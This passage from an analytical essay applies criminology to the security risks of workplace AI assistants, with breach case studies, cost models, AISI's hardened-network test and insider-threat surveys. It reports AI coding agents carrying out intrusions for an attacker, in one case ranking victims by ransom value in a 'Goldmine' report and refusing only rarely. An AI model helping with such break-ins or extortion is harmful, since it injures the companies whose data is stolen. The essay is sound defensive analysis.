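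He said he wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and he tried more than a dozen ways to get it, all of which failed. This is attraction in the Brantinghams' sense, since he knew what he wanted and who might have it. But AI vendors are unusual targets, because an accounting firm that has connected an assistant to its client files, for example, has no unreleased model.

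### The captured logs

Investigators rarely see an attacker's reasoning, but in 2026 one attacker left a record of his. He had broken into a server and was using it to attack other companies with Codex and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The server's owner noticed, downloaded the attacker's working files and gave them to OALABS, a group that analyzes malware. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* draws on more than 1,000 recorded sessions and material documenting break-ins at 14 or more companies.

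His choice of victims looks fairly indiscriminate. HEAL Security reports that he gave Claude internet address ranges, domain names and queries for Shodan, a search engine that lists devices connected to the internet. Claude then looked for services it could exploit. An address range doesn't show what a company has that is worth stealing. He could have picked some of the domain names deliberately, though, so the logs don't rule out some selection.

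After each successful break-in, Claude wrote a report estimating in dollars what the stolen data might bring, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). In one session, the attacker asked about the ransom value of data from several companies, presenting the question as security research. Claude ranked them, with amounts, in a report called "Goldmine". He also obtained a list of ways to make money, including extortion, selling the data or the access, and stealing funds directly. The agents refused him more often at this stage than at any other, but only ten times in all.

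So the attacker did care about return, but he mostly calculated it after he was inside. That makes sense when trying a target costs almost nothing. Suppose a sweep of 10,000 companies costs $5,000 and gets him into 14 of them. He needs an average of only about $357 from each of the 14 to cover his costs, so he has little reason to study any company beforehand. But if he has time to exploit only three of them properly, he will want to know which three are worth most. An assistant that quickly turns up contracts and customer records could make a company one of those three, even if it had no effect on whether he got in.

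Help Net Security notes that nothing in the logs confirms that the attacker made any money. Claude's figures were guesses about what strangers might pay, and the man who requested them was careless enough to have the same agent edit his resume, with his full name on it. He may have earned something elsewhere, but the case doesn't support the idea that a large "Goldmine" figure means a large payoff. It shows only that the figure could influence where he directed his efforts.

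### Opportunists, extortionists and spies

Attackers with different aims make the choice at different points.

| Offender | What usually decides the first choice | What a larger payoff changes |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunist | Whatever a scan or a stolen password happens to open | Which break-ins he follows up |
| Extortion group | An easy way in, or a supplier with many customers | The ransom, and the work it puts into each victim |
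| State service | Who has the information it wants | Little, unless the extra material includes that information |

Much of the evidence for this comparison comes from Anthropic, which sees attackers who use Claude and publishes the cases it considers most notable. These cases can show how some attackers behave, but not how common each type of attacker is.

One French-speaking opportunist downloaded 1.8 million different Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left inside, without assessing any particular company first. Anthropic describes the wider group as testing everything it finds and grading it for resale value. Opportunists therefore select targets by expected return only after the initial attempt, once a key works.

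That operator was a suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, so opportunists and extortionists are not sharply distinct groups. Anthropic reported in 2025 that an extortionist had also started by scanning, using Claude to look for weaknesses in thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways through which staff connect to a company's network from outside. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) reports that once he had a victim's financial records, he had Claude analyze them to set the ransom. There is little sign that he also chose his victims by their ability to pay.

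An assistant would suit this method well. An intruder in the finance employee's account could ask her assistant, just as she could, how much cash the company has and whether its insurance covers ransoms.

Some extortionists do target places where many organizations' data is concentrated. Anthropic describes another suspected ShinyHunters affiliate that appeared to specialize in breaking into suppliers to reach their customers. The attackers broke into one software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customer organizations. Over roughly 34 hours, they also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies. If the specialization was deliberate, this is the best support for the premise, because the attackers chose suppliers for the access they gave to other organizations. However, as in the Salesloft Drift theft, the data was concentrated at a supplier,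 not in one company's own assistant.

An attacker in the same group claimed to have also collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies he had broken into and extorted. Finding a second way to earn from the same victims suggests that he paid attention to return, even when the sums were small.

State intelligence services choose their targets more narrowly. Anthropic attributes one campaign to Russian espionage and identified more than 20 organizations among its targets, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The attackers were particularly interested in military drones. They exported whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. They also stole the development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. To reach particular people, they broke into at least three companies that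 run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, so they could intercept guests' connections and send them malware, which is far more work than a thief after money would need to do.

"At almost any cost" is still an overstatement, because the same spies automated most of their work, including repairing malware that security products had begun to detect. They also scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organizations. Some espionage has a broader focus. A Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic also classes as an espionage operation targeted about fifty organizations, including schools, shops and energy companies, and at least two of its members were undergraduates.

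A state service chooses targets by return only if "return" means the value of the particular information it wants. A service that wants the design of a drone part will attack the firm that makes it, whether or not the firm has an assistant. Connecting nine more archives unrelated to drones doesn't make the firm more valuable to that service, though the assistant could still be the easiest way in.

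## Whether one entrance is easier to guard

A spy will use the assistant if it is the easiest way in, which depends on who protects it. The premise about protection is that better guarding won't cancel the gain in reach. In the example of the ten stores, attacking the assistant was no longer worthwhile once fewer than 15% of attempts succeeded. A real company can't measure that success rate, but it can ask who would stop an intruder and whether putting everything behind one entrance makes their job easier.

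### Guardians, handlers and managers

The American criminologist John Eck later divided the work of Cohen and Felson's capable guardian among three roles, according to what each person looks after. Eck, Ceccato and Guerette (2024), in *A general problem-solving matrix (GPSM)*, define a guardian as someone who protects a target, such as a security officer or a resident who watches the street. A handler, who may be a parent or older sibling, has an emotional tie to a potential offender, who often behaves better around the handler for fear of losing their support. A manager, such as a landlord or bartender, owns or runs a place and mainly wants it to run well. One person can hold several roles.

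| Role | Looks after | For the finance employee's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | The target | The security team, which watches for intruders and can cut them off |
| Handler | The potential offender | The employer, through managers and colleagues who know the staff |
| Manager | The place | The administrator, who chooses connectors and settings, and the provider, which runs the service |

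A guardian has to be present, watching and willing to intervene. A security team that reads Monday's logs on Tuesday would be too late to stop intruders like those Sysdig observed, who had administrator access within ten minutes. Even an analyst who is watching at the time may hesitate to cut off the finance director's account at the end of the quarter because of one odd question, and may wait for a second.

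Against outsiders, the company has no handlers, because nobody there can reach the people who might influence a thief abroad. That leaves guardians and managers, and managers have other priorities. Colleagues will judge the administrator by whether the assistant finds what they need. Each extra connector helps it find more, and each request for approval slows it down. The provider sells its product on much the same basis, though it sometimes acts as a guardian too, as Anthropic did when it cancelled stolen Claude sessions in August 2026. Even so, a security team that wants fewer connectors will be arguing with people whose job is to add them.

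### One place to watch and one switch

A thief can take a little from each of ten separate systems without standing out in any of them, and someone has to combine ten sets of logs to see what he did. An assistant's log holds all his questions in one place and in plain language. A question about which customers have complained and how much each pays reveals more about his purpose than a list of opened files would. The company also needs only one filter to keep passwords out of the assistant's answers.

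Software flaws are also easier to fix centrally. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how fast fixes now arrive. Large technology companies fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that most servers use, had more than a thousand fixes in one month. A company that runs ten systems itself must install every fix that applies to them, whereas a provider can install a fix once for all its customers, as Microsoft did after the EchoLeak demonstration.

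Few companies can hire enough good people to do this work themselves. In *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (2026), Kobie reports that some security firms can no longer take on everyone who asks for help, though others in the industry dispute the shortage. If skilled security staff are scarce, sharing them makes sense. Gordon and Loeb's model gave another reason to share, since pooled information can be worth protecting even when the separate pieces are not.

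An administrator can also disconnect every source at once, which limits how much a thief can take but doesn't make a break-in less likely. Suppose he needs ten hours at a steady pace to find and copy everything of value, and the security team cuts him off after two. In the earlier example, a successful attack would then bring in $40,000 instead of $200,000, and he would lose $22,000 on an average attempt. However, the assistant also saves the thief time. If it lets him finish in two hours, disconnecting the sources helps only if the team does it sooner than that.

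### What one entrance leaves open

"One entrance" is also slightly misleading. The finance employee can still open the contracts folder, the spreadsheet and the code repository directly, so an intruder can too. Unless the company closes those routes, installing an assistant raises the number of entrances it must guard from ten to eleven, and the new one leads to all the others. The benefits of central protection apply fully only to attacks that come through the assistant.

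A flaw in a single entrance can expose everything behind it, as it did with McKinsey's Lilli. Ten badly protected data stores would probably have more flaws in total, but an attacker would usually need a different one for each store.

The logs may be missing as well. Nuth (2026), in *Securing AI Workloads in AWS*, notes that Amazon's Bedrock service does not record requests to models unless the customer turns recording on. Attackers check this setting first and, if recording is on, try to turn it off. Nuth works for Tenable, which sells software for detecting such attacks, and so has a commercial reason to stress the danger. However, anyone with a Bedrock account can check the default setting.

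Even a complete log is hard to interpret, because an assistant normally searches widely. Nuth points out that a data scientist testing prompts and a thief using the same key look identical to a tool that only checks settings. The two differ in behavior, such as the number, timing and origin of their requests. Those signs are more useful for detecting the theft of computing time, in which the thief sends thousands of requests, than the theft of a document, which may take four questions. Before the company had an assistant, somebody in the finance office opening the billing code would have been a good reason for an alarm, but now it's routine.

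If each of the company's 500 staff asks 20 questions a day, and an alarm flags one innocent question in 200, the security team receives 50 false alarms daily. A real intruder may set off the alarm once a year. After a month or two, few people would still investigate each alarm as if it were real.

It may also be unclear who is responsible for guarding the entrance. Amazon secures the underlying service, while the customer must handle permissions, logging and detecting misuse of valid logins. According to Nuth, most attacks on AI systems in the cloud succeed entirely within the customer's share of responsibility. A workplace assistant may also involve a third party, the supplier of a connected system. In Eck's terms, the place has several managers, and each may assume that another is guarding it.

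### Four earlier stores of secrets

Long before companies had AI assistants, they concentrated secrets in single services, and thieves broke into several of these services. The crime triangle, Eck's diagram of the three roles, does not represent time, so Eck and colleagues combine it with a method from injury research that separates what people can do before, during and after a harmful event. For example, a driving lesson may prevent a crash, and a seat belt only reduces the injuries. Similarly, central control can limit what a thief takes even when it fails to keep him out.

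LastPass, a password manager, stored the encrypted vaults of tens of millions of people. In 2022, an intruder copied source code and technical documents from its development systems, then targeted one of the four engineers who had the keys to its cloud backups. The intruder got into the engineer's home computer through a flaw in a media program and recorded the engineer's master password. Restricting the keys to four people was sensible, but it also narrowed the intruder's search for a target.

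LastPass later said that its logging had been on, but the intruder was using a senior engineer's valid credentials, so his activity was at first hard to tell from legitimate work. He had access to the cloud storage from August until late October. Cutting off his access after that could not protect customers, because he had copied their vaults and could guess at master passwords on his own machines for as long as he liked. In 2025, U.S. federal investigators linked a cryptocurrency theft of about $150 million to passwords from the breach.

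The customers' main protection was encryption that LastPass could not undo, since it did not hold their master passwords. An assistant can't offer quite the same protection, because it has to read a contract to answer questions about it.

In 2023, the support system of Okta, the login company, held recordings of browser sessions that customers had uploaded so that its staff could diagnose faults. Some of the recordings contained session tokens that still worked. Nobody had planned to collect tokens there, and an assistant's store of past conversations can also become valuable by accident.

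The intruder used the login of an automated account, which an Okta employee had apparently saved in a personal Google account. He reached files belonging to 134 customers and used stolen tokens to take over sessions at five of them. One of the five, the password manager 1Password, reported suspicious activity to Okta on 29 September, the day after the intrusion began. Okta took another two weeks to find the cause because its investigators were looking at access through support cases, while the intruder had opened the files through a different page that produced a different kind of log entry. Another customer, the security company BeyondTrust, eventually gave Okta an internet address to search for. Okta then used its central control effectively, disabling the account and cancelling the tokens.

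**Microsoft's hosted mail (2023).** Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service, accepts any login token with a valid signature, so anyone who has a signing key can forge tokens. A Chinese state-backed group obtained such a key, and Microsoft could not establish how. TechRadar's *Microsoft slammed over security flaws that led to Chinese attack* reports that the key dated from 2016 and was still active in 2023. Combined with a second flaw, the key could have opened any Exchange Online account in the world.

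The group used it on mailboxes at 22 organizations, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response*. CIO Dive reports that the group took about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone. The group could have reached far more mailboxes but used very little of that access, as one would expect of spies who want particular people's mail.

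The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel set up to investigate major incidents, concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". Schneier (2024), in *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack*, reproduces its judgment that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, particularly for a company that so many others depend on. One of the Board's reasons, according to ISACA's *Unlocking Lessons Learned From the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, was that Microsoft relied on customers to report anomalies and did not detect the theft of its key itself. The State Department had noticed the intruders in detailed logs that it paid extra for and that most customers did not have.

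Once Microsoft knew about the key, it could stop accepting the key for everyone. The Board also found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. This is some evidence that central protection can be better than Microsoft's was, though it doesn't show that any of those providers would have withstood the same group.

In 2024, hundreds of companies kept large databases with Snowflake. SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks* reports that thieves logged in as Snowflake's customers, using passwords that infostealers had taken from computers outside Snowflake's control. They did not break into Snowflake itself. Google's security company Mandiant counted about 165 affected organizations. CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake-related attacks* reports that some of the passwords were several years old and that the accounts lacked multi-factor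 authentication, a second login check such as a code from a phone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* reports that the thieves tried to sell the data and extorted many of the victims directly.

Snowflake could have required every customer to use the second check, but before the thefts it left the choice to them. Afterward, it said it was developing a plan to require the check. If the same companies had run their own databases, no one could have made that decision for all of them. The case therefore supports both sides, since it shows that split responsibility leaves accounts exposed and that a provider could easily protect them.

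Apart from LastPass, the providers were much better at stopping a theft than at preventing or noticing it. Stopping a theft reduces the number of victims and the damage to each, but it probably does little to deter a thief who expects to copy what he wants before the provider stops him.

### The attacks nobody sees

All four companies are well known for their security failures. A provider that blocks ten thousand attempts makes no news, and may not know how many would have succeeded without its protection. A list of famous breaches therefore makes concentration look riskier than it is. But the list may also omit break-ins that a provider never noticed, which would make concentration look safer than it is.

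To find out whether hosted systems are safer than ones companies run themselves, researchers would have to match companies by size and industry, then compare how often intruders got in. They would also have to account for undetected break-ins, because a small firm with its own mail server may never find out that somebody has been reading its mail. Published studies of this kind are hard to find. Even a good one could be biased, because companies choose their own arrangement, and those that still run old servers may be careless in other ways.

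Microsoft's mail system offers a rough comparison, because the company runs it for some customers and sells it to others as software for their own servers. In early 2021, attackers exploited flaws in the self-run version to break into tens of thousands of organizations. The hosted version was unaffected. Each server's owner had to install the patch and then check whether attackers had already got in. In July 2025, attackers used flaws in SharePoint to break into self-run servers, and the hosted service was again unaffected.

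The stolen key in 2023 opened mailboxes at only 22 organizations, though the victims included senior American officials. The hosted service did far better by number of victims, but far worse by how much the attackers could have reached with one secret. This is what one would expect if pooling makes break-ins rarer and larger. But these are only a few incidents, and they aren't direct evidence about AI assistants, which are newer and have more ways in than a mail server.

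### Cheaper attacks

Attacks are getting easier to carry out, whatever defenders gain from a single entrance. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's 24 November finding that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. As late as 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) had noted record numbers of software repairs but no comparable rise in attacks.

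The attackers used programs written to test a company's own defenses, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These programs search exhaustively, learn immediately from failed attempts and cost little to run. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses the attackers exploited. It thinks good security practice can prevent "nearly everything" it has seen, and that the attacks are noisy enough to detect easily, though later tools may be quieter.

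That favors a single entrance if having one helps a company do routine security work properly. The NCSC warns that AI can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years, and a company with ten systems has more places to forget one. But an assistant's connectors need their own keys, and the old systems still have theirs, so adding an assistant gives the company more keys to track.

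A result from a week later is harder to reconcile with confidence in good security practice. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run without human help. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

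The test network imitated that of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and the models had to gain control of the part that held the research. The network had single sign-on, a separate computer for administrators and automated protection on its machines. The models formed and tested hypotheses about the hardened services and built their own tools. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median cost and time of a run.

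| Model | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 | 15.4 hours |

AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, so an OpenAI customer could not simply use them to run the same attack. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today. But a human adviser or a larger budget might have improved the models' results.

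Zero Energy also had security controls and alarms, but no person or AI system was responding to the intrusion, so in Eck's sense it had no guardian willing to intervene. The intrusion took fifteen hours, which would have given a competent security team a long time to respond. The test is therefore good evidence that hardening alone no longer keeps out the best models, but weak evidence about what happens when a security team is responding. The NCSC was describing attackers who mostly use weaker models, so its advice can be right about them and still become less reliable as better models spread. The NCSC's response to the test, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), describes the progress of frontier models as changing the risk calculus for all organizations.

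Cheaper attacks move the break-even point, but they don't always make concentration matter more. Suppose an attempt now costs the same and succeeds one time in ten whether the target is the assistant or a single store. The other figures are the same as in the earlier example, with $200,000 accessible through the assistant and $20,000 in each store.

| Cost of one attempt | Expected return, assistant | Expected return, one store | Success rate at which attacking the assistant breaks even |
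|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | −$10,000 | −$28,000 | 15% |
| $5,000 | $15,000 | −$3,000 | 2.5% |
| $168 | $19,832 | $1,832 | 0.08% |

If an attack costs $30,000, neither target is worth attacking. At $5,000 only the assistant is, so combining the data attracts the attacker. At $168 both are worth attacking, and keeping the stores separate would no longer keep attackers away, though the company would still lose less in each breach.

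Real costs are probably well above the bottom row for now. AISI's $168 covered only running the model. An attacker also has to choose a victim, get a first foothold, obtain a capable model without safeguards and, if the attack succeeds, sell the data or negotiate a ransom. As long as that work takes people and money, reach can determine whether an attack is profitable.

If the whole cost of an attempt did fall to $168, protection would have to be close to perfect to make attacking the assistant unprofitable. Suppose good practice stopped 99 attempts in 100, a generous reading of "nearly everything". The hundred attempts would cost the attacker $16,800, and the one that succeeded would bring in $200,000.

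## What changes for insiders

Better protection against outsiders does little to stop an insider, a person who misuses legitimate access. An employee who comes across a list of salaries is an insider in this sense only if they misuse it, for example by copying it for a recruiter. How much an assistant helps an insider depends on the insider's position.

An ordinary user can ask the assistant questions but cannot change how it works. An administrator may also be able to read other people's conversations or edit the assistant's standing instructions. An employee of the company that runs the assistant or one of its connectors may be able to reach many customers' data. An outsider using a stolen staff account has an insider's access, but the company never chose to trust him and he has no job there to lose.

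### Files that colleagues shared too widely

Because an assistant inherits its user's permissions, it gives ordinary users no new formal access, but it may show them a great deal they have never seen. Whoever sets up a SharePoint site can make it private or public, and Microsoft says "public" opens it to everyone in the organization. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* calls oversharing the largest data security risk in deploying Copilot. Its example is a site with sensitive personnel documents, open to all staff, that may have gone unnoticed while people had to navigate to it themselves.

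John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, points out that an average employee might need many hours to find colleagues' salaries or planned layoffs, and that the effort alone often kept this information safe. Nobody planned this protection. An assistant can find the same information in seconds and summarize it, so the user needs neither patience nor much understanding of the subject.

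An assistant can even present an opportunity to someone who wasn't looking for one. In the comedy sketch that prompted John's article, an employee asks Copilot to help write her goals for the quarter and learns from a restructuring file that her job ends in February. *Understanding the Perpetration of Employee Computer Crime in the Organisational Context* (Willison, 2006) describes an older classification of workplaces vulnerable to computer crime. In one type, "the land of opportunity", dishonest employees exploit loopholes they notice during their daily work. An assistant that brings up confidential files in answer to innocent questions will make such discoveries more common.

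Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, reports a survey by the software vendor CoreView in which two-thirds of organizations had delayed or cancelled Copilot. Of the respondents at those organizations, 73% said the reason was fear that it would surface confidential information. That is about half the sample, somewhat less than the two-thirds in the article's opening line. The survey measures security leaders' fears, which may differ a good deal from what their staff do.

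### Looking for merger plans

Suppose a sales manager at the finance employee's company will join a competitor in two weeks. He has heard a rumor that his current company plans to buy another firm, and he wants to bring his new employer the details. The plans are on a site that somebody made public by mistake. The figures below are illustrative.

| | By hand | Through the assistant |
|---|---|---|
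| Time | Six hours | Ten minutes |
| Knowledge needed | Where the plans might be, the project's code name, how to read a valuation | That a purchase may be coming |
| Chance of finding the plans | 20% | 80% |
| Traces left | Records of 40 opened files, mostly unrelated to his work | Records of four questions and the six files behind the answers |
| Explanation if someone asks | Hard to think of | He was planning next year's sales |

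An AI assistant gives an insider a plausible work reason for looking for secrets, because his first question can be one an honest colleague would ask, such as what might affect his customers next year. If the answer mentions a confidential purchase, he can say the assistant brought it up. That excuse becomes less believable once he asks about the price.

Suppose the plans are worth $3,000 to him and his time is worth $50 an hour. Before accounting for punishment, he can expect to gain $300 by searching by hand (0.2 × $3,000 − $300) and about $2,390 by using the assistant. He faces a more serious prospect of punishment than a thief abroad, because his employer knows who he is and where he is going. If punishment would cost him $50,000, including the loss of his new job, a 0.6% chance of it is enough to cancel the expected gain from searching by hand. With the assistant, the chance has to reach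 4.8%, so the company would need to be about eight times as likely to catch him to deter him.

An organization does get better evidence about insiders who use an AI assistant. Microsoft automatically logs who used Copilot, when and where, and which files it drew on for the answer. Microsoft says it keeps these logs for 180 days by default, so they might be gone if stolen plans turned up at a competitor seven months later. According to Microsoft's training material, the audit log records that a search took place but not the user's words, so an investigator needs separate tools to see them. Microsoft's *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses* explains that the questions and answers themselves are stored in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox.

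The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* describes a flaw that reportedly let users have Copilot summarize a file without leaving an entry in the audit log. Microsoft fixed it on 17 August 2025, and Tony Redmond confirms in *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) that the audit records now include the SharePoint files Copilot consulted.

Even a complete record doesn't change the sales manager's chance of punishment unless somebody reads it, and it won't deter him unless he knows about it. At 20 questions a day, he would have asked about 200 in his last two weeks, which one person could read in about an hour. That is much easier than watching all 500 staff. If nobody reads the record, the assistant may lower his risk, since he no longer has to open 40 unfamiliar files.

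### How criminologists study dishonest employees

Willison and Siponen (2009), in *Overcoming the insider*, argued that companies had relied on policies and training to stop computer crime by their staff, and had made little progress in understanding it from the offender's side. They proposed using crime scripts to apply situational crime prevention. These scripts set out the steps an offender must complete, in order, from preparation to disposing of the gains.

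One example is a British council employee who wanted to authorize fictitious invoices. The invoicing system gave employees access to different parts so that nobody could complete the process alone. But his colleagues did not lock their computers, so he waited until they had left the office, used their machines to create a false customer account, and approved the invoices himself. The fraud succeeded even though the division of work was functioning as intended. Writing down the steps makes it easy to see that computers that lock themselves after a few idle minutes would have hindered him.

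Willison and Siponen's article argues for a method but doesn't test whether the method reduces crime. The article still helps show what the assistant changes for the sales manager. Working by hand, he has to guess where the plans are, search, open files, read them and decide which ones matter. The assistant reduces this work to a few questions. At any of the old steps, he might have given up or a colleague might have noticed him.

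*Why Individual Employees Commit Malicious Computer Abuse* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2020) tested routine activity theory on employees, with 352 usable responses from an online panel of people from a wide range of organizations. Each respondent read one of three stories about an employee who steals data to sell: client records to a noncompeting company, a product design to a competitor, or unpublished financial results to an investment firm. Respondents then rated the situation on seven-point scales, including whether they would do the same.

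The table gives the strength of each influence on that intention. A value of 0.5 means that when the influence rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same, the intention rises by half a standard deviation.

| Influence | Client records | Product design | Financial results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Suitability of the target | 0.28 | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.20 |
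| Guardianship | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.18 | −0.12 (not significant) |

Motivation mattered most in every story. The suitability result is the most relevant to assistants, because Luo and colleagues measured suitability by asking whether respondents would have access to the data, know where it was stored and be able to use it without difficulty. An assistant doesn't change formal access, but it makes data easier to find and use. Respondents who were more confident in their hacking skills also rated the targets as more suitable. An assistant might give some of that confidence to people without those skills, though Luo and colleagues did not test this.

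Guardianship, which meant security policies, training and computer monitoring, didn't significantly reduce the intention to steal in any of the stories. In the product design story it was associated with a stronger intention, which the paper calls counterintuitive. On this evidence, a company should not count on staff being deterred just because a log exists.

The survey has limits. Respondents said what they would do in a story, and between 54% and 64% of them found their story at least somewhat realistic. They also rated the target and their own intention in the same questionnaire, so someone drawn to stealing may have been quicker to see the data as easy to steal. *Examining employee computer abuse intentions* also used scenarios, on the grounds that measuring actual behavior would be impossible.

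*Insider threats in a financial institution* (2015) measured behavior, using seven months of access records to calculate the time between unauthorized attempts to open an application. The results supported using routine activity theory to explain why some applications are more exposed than others. This is stronger evidence than a survey of intentions, but the method would miss the sales manager, who makes no unauthorized attempts because he has permission to open every file he reads.

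In *Deterrence and Prevention-based Model to Mitigate Information Security Insider Threats in Organisations*, Safa, Maple and colleagues (2019) surveyed 444 employees of British companies in online commerce, banking and education. They asked about the five aims of situational prevention. Increasing the effort, increasing the risk and reducing the rewards were significantly linked to attitudes against misconduct. Reducing provocations (p = 0.064) and removing excuses (p = 0.056) narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

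Safa, Maple and colleagues (2018) found in a sister study, *Motivation and opportunity based model to reduce information security insider threats*, that removing excuses did have a significant effect. It is therefore unclear how much it matters that an assistant gives the sales manager an excuse.

The 2019 questionnaire asked employees whether they agreed with statements such as that tracking their access affects their attitude toward misconduct. Employees who agreed either believe that tracking influences them or want to appear to believe it. Even the section labeled "actual behaviour" relied on employees' descriptions of themselves. This may help explain why risk mattered in this survey while guardianship had no deterrent effect in Luo and colleagues' survey, which asked about the controls that employers had in place. The two surveys' findings on ease are more alike, and they fit the idea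 that an assistant makes theft more tempting by making it easier, though neither survey asked about assistants.

### Administrators and providers' employees

An administrator often already has so much access that an assistant adds little to the damage he could do. *Insider Cyber Extortion Plot Against Industrial Firm Lands Engineer in Prison* (Townsend, 2026) describes an infrastructure engineer from New Jersey who, without needing AI, deleted administrator accounts, reset hundreds of passwords and demanded 20 bitcoin to spare his employer's servers. A court sentenced him to 32 months in prison.

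An assistant does add a searchable record of everyone's questions. In the merger example, a dishonest administrator with access to that record could learn the target and the buyer's concerns from the finance director's questions, without looking for the plans.

An administrator who can edit the assistant's instructions could slant its answers, as an intruder could have done at McKinsey. Unlike the intruder, the administrator wouldn't need to exploit a flaw, and the edit would look like part of the job.

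An administrator has less to fear from the log than the sales manager does. Microsoft logs administrators' changes to Copilot's settings. The training material mentioned earlier says otherwise, but it is probably out of date. However, an administrator may also be the person who reviews those logs or decides how long to keep employees' conversations, so the company could be relying on the offender to police himself. Dividing these duties among different people reduces this risk, but a small company may have only one person to do them all.

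A provider's employee could reach many organizations' files, so a bribe too expensive for one company's files may be worth paying. TechRadar's *Are employees to blame for rise in insider access threats?* reports that in 2025 criminals bribed overseas customer support staff at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, to obtain customer data. The incident cost Coinbase around $360 million. To Coinbase's customers, these were a provider's employees misusing access they needed for their work.

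An AI provider may restrict its employees much more tightly than Coinbase restricted its support staff. But any log of what the provider's staff looked at belongs to the provider, so a customer can do little to check this unless it plants traceable prompts, as Dragos did.

### Paying staff for access

Outsiders can also pay an employee to misuse an account, or buy the login. *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarizes a report by the security company Intel 471 on 85 records of this trade. Of these, 45 were attempts to recruit insiders, 15 came from people who claimed to offer inside access or abilities, and 12 advertised services that relied on an insider. Advertisers offered payment for each action, a single price for access or data, a share of the revenue, or a fee for introducing a colleague. Some proposed holding the money in escrow or paying in stages,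 because neither side had much reason to trust the other.

Flashpoint, another security company, found a much larger trade. It counted 12,653 insider posts in July 2026, according to TechRadar, but only 1,132 were unique, so each unique post appeared about eleven times on average. Three-quarters of the unique posts came from insiders offering their services, whereas in Intel 471's records, recruiters outnumbered the people offering access. The two companies may have watched different forums or classified posts differently. Neither count shows how many deals went through, and posters can lie about where they work.

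The criminals in Intel 471's records wanted employees who could retrieve restricted information, reset accounts, reroute shipments or transfer a phone number to another SIM card. An assistant that only answers questions can't reroute a shipment, but it could help an insider retrieve information, so a recruiter would no longer need someone in the right department. In a company that shares files too widely, a junior employee could use the assistant to find merger plans as easily as a finance director could, and would probably accept less money. Recruiters could also supply the questions. This is a reasonable inference from what an assistant does, but neither count contains evidence that recruiters have started to think this way.

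### Searching from a stolen account

Varonis' *Your AI Assistant Is an Attacker's Favorite Recon Tool* (2026) argues that Copilot has made a stolen account much more useful to an intruder. Intruders used to browse sites and search the mailbox for promising words, which took time and left a trail of opened files. Now they can ask Copilot for what they want and get a summary drawn from the whole environment. Varonis says that this leaves a few Copilot queries in place of dozens of file records, and that security teams may miss those queries if their alarms look for unusual file access.

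Varonis sells software that removes excess permissions, so it benefits if customers believe this. The claim about effort is still plausible. An outsider gains more from the assistant than the sales manager does, because the outsider doesn't know the company's projects, its people or where it keeps things. The claim about traces is less convincing. Microsoft's logs list the files behind each answer, so a team can find the evidence if it has adjusted its alarms to look for it.

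An outsider also doesn't know what the account's owner usually asks. If he used the finance employee's account to ask how the company organizes its departments, the question would look odd coming from someone who had worked there for years. However, if he is caught, he usually loses only access to the account.

Varonis also predicts that criminals will charge more for accounts that come with Copilot, "if they aren't already". A higher price would be good evidence that buyers value the assistant, especially if accounts at similar companies without one sold for less. Varonis shows advertisements for company accounts but doesn't compare prices for accounts with and without an assistant.

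In February 2026, Microsoft acknowledged a fault in Copilot Chat. According to John, the assistant could summarize emails labeled confidential in a user's own drafts and sent mail, despite rules meant to prevent it. An employee would have learned nothing new, since he had written those emails himself, but an intruder in his account could have learned a great deal.

### Few recorded thefts

Crime by insiders is common. *Going beyond deterrence* (2022) cites research that ties between nearly a third and half of major security breaches to insiders. But documented cases of an employee using a workplace assistant to find and steal data are still hard to find at the end of 2026. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that his company had seen "many cases" of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had it. He gave no number and named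 no company, and Zenity sells tools to control agents. He was also describing disclosure, which can happen by accident, rather than theft.

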